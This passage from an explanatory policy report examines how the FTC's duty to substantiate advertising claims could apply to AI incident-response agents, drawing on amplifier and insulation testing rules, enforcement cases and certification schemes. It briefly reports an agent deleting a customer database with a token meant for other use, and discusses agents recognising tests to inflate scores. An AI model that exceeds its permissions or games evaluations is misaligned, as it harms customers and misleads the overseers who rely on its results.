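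The buyers of AI agents are also different. *Developing Rational Standards for an Advertising Substantiation Policy* (Shafer, 1986) reports that consumers and consumer groups showed little interest when the FTC published advertisers' evidence in the 1970s. A bank about to let an agent into its live systems has much more reason to read a test report, and it has engineers who can understand it. If enough large customers refused to consider vendors without test results, silence would count against a vendor, as Grossman and Milgrom expected, and vendors would test to win contracts whatever the FTC did. Small customers could also benefit if vendors published the results.

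Peltzman reasoned that false advertising mostly fools first-time buyers, because people who have tried a product know what it is like. This should hold for an agent that often fails to find the cause of an incident, since customers can cancel their subscriptions. It doesn't hold for rare disasters, because a satisfied customer may renew for two years before the agent deletes something important. The duty to substantiate is therefore most useful for safety claims, where buyers learn the least from experience, although these claims also cost the most to test.

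The share-price studies apply least well here because they covered listed companies, many of them household names. A privately owned start-up has no share price to fall, though it may worry that an FTC case would scare off its customers or future investors.

### What agent vendors disclose now

Any effect on agent vendors would start from a low level of disclosed testing. In the *2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues reviewed what developers had disclosed about 30 prominent agents. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. The index covers chat-based agents, web browsers and business software, rather than incident-response agents in particular, but the product pages of AWS, Microsoft and Cognition fit the pattern because they give no failure rate.

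A vendor that publishes no test results may still have excellent records that it keeps from competitors. US law requires it to hold evidence, not to publish it. Every agent vendor could therefore comply fully with the duty without changing the index's figures, so public disclosure is a poor measure of whether the duty works, although it is the only measure that outsiders can easily collect.

No published study appears to have measured whether the recent AI-washing cases changed what vendors claim or how much they test. Researchers could begin to study the claims by comparing archived product pages from before and after September 2024, when the FTC announced Operation AI Comply. They would need a comparison group, because agents improved quickly over the same period and a bolder claim may have become true. Measuring how much vendors test would be harder, because it would require access to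 their internal records or a confidential survey.

A single change of wording, such as AWS's move from "resolves" to "helps investigate and resolve", is weak evidence that a duty to substantiate makes sellers claim less. AWS may have made the change because its lawyers had read the FTC's orders, but it may also have done so because customers complained or because it decided that buyers prefer an agent that asks before acting.

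## How could the duty be applied to agents, and where could it backfire?

The duty to substantiate already covers claims about AI agents. To apply it, the FTC can keep suing one company at a time, publish guidance on what common claims imply, or require every vendor that quotes a success rate to use the same test. Buyers and insurers can also rely on outside testers, with or without a new law.

### Suing one company at a time

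At present, the FTC picks a company, works out what its advertising claims, weighs the Pfizer factors and decides whether the evidence was good enough. A general standard suits a product that changes quickly, because regulators don't have to rewrite a rule when agents gain a new ability. The law firm DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 AI-washing cases filed by the FTC between 2024 and May 2026. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses, so an agent vendor can't assume that the FTC will ignore business software.

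The main weakness of this approach is that the FTC often struggles to obtain money. Until 2021, it could go straight to federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act and ask for refunds or the company's profits. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes this as the agency's main way of getting money for a first violation. That year, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* that Section 13(b) allows only orders about future conduct, overturning a $1.27 billion award in a payday loan case. The FTC can still seek money in other ways, but an ordinary case about an unsupported claim may not meet their conditions.

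| Route to money | What the FTC needs | Would it work against a vendor that advertised an untested 99.9%? |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | The company's agreement | Yes, if the vendor would rather pay than fight |
| An order first, then a suit for compensation | A final order from an administrative case, then proof in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | Possibly, but slowly, and a vendor that ran some tests has a better defence |
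| Breach of an FTC rule | A rule that covers the conduct | Only if the vendor also broke a rule, as the FTC alleged of Air AI |
| Breach of an order | An earlier order against the same company | Not for a first violation |
| Penalty offence | An earlier litigated decision, and proof that the vendor knew the practice was unlawful | Possibly, if the FTC had sent it a notice |

In May 2026, CMG Media and two smaller marketing firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over an "Active Listening" tool. They had allegedly told small businesses that the tool used AI to pick up conversations near smart devices, when they were reselling email lists. DLA Piper points out that without a settlement, the FTC would have needed a final order and then a second case in federal court. A vendor with good lawyers can use this requirement in negotiations, particularly if its agent works fairly well and the dispute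 is only about whether the vendor ran enough tests.

The penalty-offence route lets the FTC penalise a company for a practice the agency has already condemned in a case against someone else. The FTC must prove that the company knew the practice had been condemned, so it sends companies notices. In April 2023, it sent one about substantiation to roughly 670 sellers of non-prescription drugs, homeopathic products, dietary supplements and functional foods (FTC, 2023). Venable's *New Notice of Penalty Offenses* (2023) lists five practices covered by the notice, starting with making objective claims without adequate support.

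The maximum penalty for each violation has been $53,088 since January 2025 (National Law Review, 2026, *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations*). It didn't rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented the collection of the inflation data needed to adjust it (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). The law counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so a web page that stayed up for 30 days could in theory cost its owner about $1.6 million. However, a court must consider how much the owner was to blame and what it can pay.

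The FTC could send the same notice to agent vendors. The decisions it lists as the basis for the notice include cases about petrol, car brakes and a plastic additive as well as medicines. But it can't add DoNotPay or Workado to the list, because only litigated decisions count and both companies settled.

Trade groups doubt that these notices are valid. CHPA's *Petition for withdrawal of notice of penalty offenses* (2023), from an association of consumer healthcare companies, argued that the notice set an unlawful standard of evidence, failed to establish that recipients had actual knowledge, and would violate due process if enforced. Natural Products Insider, a trade publication, also questioned whether penalties based on mass notices would survive in court, and said only one case had interpreted the provision. These objections would help a vendor that had staged 200 incidents, which could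 say that the FTC had never ruled that 200 was too few, more than a vendor that received the notice and then advertised 99.9% without measuring anything, which could hardly plead ignorance.

Vendors have a similar complaint about case-by-case enforcement in general, because they learn how much evidence is enough only after the FTC has objected to another vendor's evidence. The FTC can fairly reply that a vendor in doubt should claim less. That is good advice for a success rate but less helpful for a word such as "autonomous", whose meaning may be in dispute.

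### Guidance on what agent claims imply

The FTC could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the meanings it will assume for claims about agents. It has already published guides on how the ban on deception applies to words such as "recycled" and "degradable" in environmental advertising. Guidance for agents might state that "no human in the loop" rules out help from the vendor's staff as well as the customer's, and that a success rate must include the incidents an agent declined. The FTC should first survey software managers on whether they read the phrases this way, but the survey would probably cost much less than a thorough test of one agent.

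The main objection to FTC guidance is that it isn't legally binding. If a vendor disagrees with the FTC's reading of a phrase, the agency still has to prove what buyers understood. The FTC's environmental guides advise that plastic sold as "degradable" should break down completely within a year after normal disposal. But in its case against ECM Biofilms, which sold an additive to plastics manufacturers, the FTC relied on evidence that many consumers expected the plastic to break down within five years.

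Even so, most companies would probably rather follow published advice than argue about it, and the FTC can correct a mistake in guidance more easily than one in a regulation. The FTC can also try out a requirement as guidance before making it binding. In 2010 it advised makers of multichannel amplifiers on which channels to run at full power during a test, and the *Trade Regulation Rule Relating to Power Output Claims for Amplifiers* (2024) later made that advice binding.

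Guidance on wording would not make vendors' figures comparable, though. Two vendors could agree on what "resolves" means and still get very different rates from the same agent if one tested it on easier incidents.

### One test for everyone who quotes a figure

Buyers of home amplifiers had this problem in the early 1970s. Makers advertised power in watts but measured it under different conditions. An amplifier's output depends on the loudspeaker's impedance, which is roughly its electrical resistance. In the FTC's example, an amplifier that delivers 550 watts at 2 ohms delivers 215 at 8 ohms. Output also depends on how much distortion the tester accepts, so an amplifier might produce 20 watts at 0.5% distortion and 30 watts at 5%.

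In 1974 the FTC fixed some of the conditions for testing amplifier power. For instance, the test had to take place in still air at 77°F or above, so that nobody could cool an amplifier to run it at a higher power than it could sustain at home. Sellers could still choose the distortion limit, the frequency range and, in some cases, the impedance, provided they disclosed them. Nearly fifty years later, FTC staff found dozens of cases in which sellers advertised the same equipment with significantly different power ratings, and traced the differences to the test conditions. The FTC concluded that disclosing the conditions was unlikely to prevent deception, because the average buyer could not convert one rating into another.

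Since August 2024 the rule has worked like this:

1. A seller that makes a claim about an amplifier's power must state the power measured at 8 ohms, from 20 to 20,000 hertz (about the range of human hearing), with no more than 1% distortion and noise.
2. The amplifier must first run at full rated power for at least five minutes.
3. The seller must label the result "FTC Power Output Rating" and display it more prominently than any other power figure, without using a footnote or asterisk.
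4. Next to a power rating from any other method, the seller must write "This rating was not tested under the FTC standard".

A similar rule for agents would standardize the conditions that vendors can now choose to their advantage, especially the mix of incidents, the agent's permissions and what counts as human help. It would also help the FTC obtain money, because breaking a rule can lead directly to penalties and compensation.

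The amplifier rule's history also suggests that the settlement between Texas and Pieces Technologies may achieve less than it appears to, since it lets the company keep its own metrics if it defines them. An engineer choosing an agent would understand such definitions better than most people buying a stereo, but couldn't recalculate one vendor's success rate under another's definition without the raw results.

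It is less clear that anyone could design a stable test for agents, because an agent's success rate also depends on the customer's systems, whereas an amplifier's power depends mostly on the amplifier. Home insulation is a more encouraging precedent. The FTC's *Labeling and Advertising of Home Insulation* (2005) requires sellers to base claims about R-value, a measure of resistance to heat flow, on specified laboratory tests. The FTC chose not to require figures for performance in actual use, which would vary from house to house, but it did require tests to allow for predictable decline, because some foams insulate less well as they age and loose insulation settles. A test for agents could similarly include signs of age in a customer's system, such as outdated documentation and forgotten credentials.

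Keeping the test current would be harder. The FTC updated its insulation tests in 1996, in 2005 and again with its *Labeling and Advertising of Home Insulation* (2019). Its latest amplifier changes took effect about 44 months after the first public notice. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double about 12 times in that time. The test would probably become too easy for agents long before the FTC finished updating it.

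A more practical rule might fix only the definitions and the format of the results, and let an outside body write new incidents every few months. Some hidden incidents could carry over between editions, so that results from different dates remained roughly comparable. NIST has run a voluntary programme with hidden test data, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, since July 2026. Its first three tasks are in image analysis, so it doesn't yet help anyone choose an agent.

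Until such a test exists, the FTC could treat agents as it treats radiant barriers, which reduce heating and cooling costs by reflecting heat. According to RIMA International's *FTC Letter*, sellers should not claim R-values for these products because no generally accepted test exists. They can still claim energy savings if they have a reasonable basis. Agent vendors could likewise report what happened in their own tests without quoting a single rate for all production incidents.

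Manufacturers object that a single test treats unusual products unfairly. The Consumer Technology Association told the FTC that some amplifiers are not designed for the standard conditions. The FTC replied that the association had not identified any affected manufacturers, and that a company could add a second rating or make no claim about power. But the agency had already corrected one mistake of this kind, an initial proposal for a 0.1% distortion limit that many valve amplifiers could not have met at any power.

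The Consumer Technology Association's *Petition for Rule Clarification or, in the Alternative, Amendment* also sought confirmation that the new test did not apply to products designed, tested and manufactured before August 2024. Each change to a test for agents would raise the same question about agents already on the market.

### Outside testers and who pays them

NIST's other work on agents is also voluntary. In February, NIST created its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), promising guidelines for industry standards and security evaluations that could help buyers compare products. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on how to identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. Better controls of this kind could have stopped the agent at PocketOS from using a token meant for web addresses to delete a database.

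Also in October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which it calls "super intelligence". It describes a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The deletion at PocketOS would probably qualify, so a test of incident-response agents could use this definition to count serious failures. But none of NIST's work rates particular incident-response agents for buyers.

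A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers something closer to that with AIUC-1, a certification for agents launched in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls on subjects such as safety, security and reliability, with an annual audit and quarterly technical tests. AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate, while an accredited auditor, such as Schellman, collects evidence and writes the report. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that certified companies could display the AIUC-1 mark on their entries in its public registry.

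AIUC also sells insurance for certified agents. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the voice AI company ElevenLabs was the first to get such a policy, and that certification involves more than 5,000 simulations of attacks and other hostile situations. Passing all of them wouldn't establish a 99.9% success rate for customers' ordinary work, even though 3,000 runs without a failure can support that rate, because hostile simulations are not a random sample of that work.

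The vendor decides which agent to certify and which auditor to hire, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost their insurance business money. Kvist of AIUC told Fortune (2025) that agents that passed the audit could get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags are cheaper to insure.

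This is a good reason to expect AIUC to care about expensive accidents, but a weaker reason to trust a vendor's success rate, because an agent that fails harmlessly at half its tasks may be cheap to insure. The insurer also pays only up to the policy limit, and it could raise a risky agent's premium or exclude certain losses instead of refusing the certificate.

Large customers could instead commission tests jointly, or a standards body could collect fees from vendors and assign the testers. Either way, no tester's income would depend on pleasing one vendor. Another approach is to hold testers directly responsible, as the insulation rule does for laboratories whose results sellers use for R-value claims.

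A certificate doesn't relieve the vendor of its duty to substantiate its claims. Zeltser recommends that buyers ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditor examined, and request the results of the latest quarterly test.

### How stricter rules could make things worse

**Vendors may switch to vague praise.** An amplifier-style rule would give them another reason to, since it would apply only to vendors that quote a figure. The insulation rule avoids this problem because manufacturers must put the R-value on their labels and fact sheets even if they never advertise it. A similar rule for agents would go well beyond the duty to substantiate and would depend on a test that does not exist yet.

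**Vendors may publish fewer results.** Published failures give regulators, competitors and customers' lawyers evidence to use against a vendor, so a vendor that publishes nothing is harder to challenge. NIST, NSA and CISA encourage organisations to report incidents to the government and share information publicly, but the FTC can demand similar records, as it has in its 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. How much this discourages publication is unknown.

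The FTC could promise to count prominent disclosure of failures in a vendor's favour when deciding whether to bring a case. This would be consistent with the ban on deception, because an advertisement that discloses the product's failures is less likely to mislead. But the promise would not bind state officials or private plaintiffs. Courts protect scientific papers more strongly than advertising, although a vendor that quotes its own paper on a product page is advertising.

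**Outside evaluators may become more cautious.** The FTC has reportedly planned to demand records from outside AI organisations too. A large company can pass a 50-page demand to its lawyers, but a small non-profit might have to stop testing to answer it. Evaluators could respond by keeping fewer notes, and vendors might stop giving them access to unreleased products. The FTC does sometimes need an evaluator's records, since the public version of the university report on Evolv's scanners left out many unfavourable results. The FTC could limit the damage by asking the vendor first and approaching the evaluator only for records that are missing or appear altered.

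**Developers may tune agents to the test.** The amplifier rule sets a minimum temperature to prevent one such trick. With agents, developers could train on the test incidents, or an agent could learn to recognise the test. Some tuning would benefit customers, such as when the test includes forgotten access tokens and agents learn to leave all such tokens alone. But if an agent learns to avoid only the tokens in the test, its score will improve while customers remain at risk. The tester can reduce this problem by changing the hidden incidents often.

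**Small vendors may not be able to afford the test.** The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Reducing Anti-Competitive Regulatory Barriers* says the amplifier rule burdens boutique makers and small businesses. The FTC had expected the rule to add little cost because manufacturers already tested their amplifiers' power. It couldn't assume that agent vendors already do comparable testing. A $300,000 test would cost 30% of revenue for a start-up with $1 million in sales, but 0.03% for a company with $1 billion.

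The required testing should depend on the claim, and small vendors should not be exempt, because their agents can delete a customer's database as easily as a large vendor's can. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each could judge 100 staged repairs in about 17 hours, and a small vendor could then advertise the results of those 100 repairs. A shared test system would reduce the cost further.

### What the First Amendment allows

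The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits how government in the US can restrict truthful advertising. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, a restriction must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than reasonably necessary.

The appeals court decision most relevant to proof requirements is *POM Wonderful* (2015). The FTC had found that the company lacked adequate support for its advertising claims about pomegranate juice and several diseases, including heart disease and prostate cancer. The appeals court in Washington largely upheld the FTC's decision. It accepted a requirement of at least one randomised clinical trial for every future claim that a POM product treats or prevents a disease, but rejected the FTC's requirement of two. The court thought the FTC had not justified a blanket demand for a second trial, which might keep useful and truthful information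 from consumers.

Abbott made a similar argument about Kellogg's All-Bran campaign, but the argument carries more weight when a court accepts it. The FTC may still be able to require two trials in some cases. The same court allowed that requirement for Aspercreme in 1986, after the agency explained why painkillers needed it.

For agents, this suggests that the FTC could defend requiring about 3,000 runs without a failure before a vendor advertises "99.9%", since the vendor chose that figure. Requiring as many runs for every statement about reliability would be harder to defend, because it would prevent a vendor from honestly reporting the results of 200 runs. The agency should therefore let vendors make modest claims based on limited evidence, provided the advertisement makes clear how limited it is.

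Courts are generally more lenient about required disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. The amplifier label probably meets these conditions, and the FTC made its wording more neutral. An earlier version read "This rating does not meet the FTC standard", which the industry feared would disparage accepted international standards.

### A claim that the vendor could support

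The invented advertisement says, "Our agent resolves 99.9% of production incidents safely, with no human in the loop." A vendor with good test records could replace it with something like this, where the results are also invented:

> **Our agent fixed 87% of staged incidents without help. It still needs an engineer on call.**
>
> In September 2026 we tested version 4.2 of our agent on 3,000 new incidents, on copies of four common types of online shop system. The agent could restart services and undo releases but had no permission to delete data. It fixed 2,610 incidents alone and another 240 after an engineer approved or corrected a step. It failed to fix 141 and made nine worse. "Fixed" means the fault had not returned a day later and the repair had caused no other damage. Our website describes every failure.

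The headline includes the most important limits because many people will read nothing else. If the vendor is short of space, it can use the headline alone because the smaller text doesn't contradict it.

If the 3,000 runs were independent, the agent's true success rate on incidents like these is probably within about one percentage point of 87%. The rate of harmful repairs is less certain, because nine in 3,000 is one in 333, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 190. A customer with 600 similar incidents a year should expect about two harmful repairs, which is why the advertisement says to keep an engineer on call.

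Some customers will expect a success rate of about 87%, even though the advertisement doesn't promise them one. The vendor therefore needs evidence that its four test systems and 3,000 incidents resemble those of its customers. When it replaces version 4.2, it should repeat the test or make clear that the results are for an older version.

This vendor may lose sales to a rival that still advertises 99.9%, because a buyer who reads only the headlines will prefer the rival's agent. The buyer can ask both companies for their test records, and the honest vendor can challenge the rival's claim at NAD.
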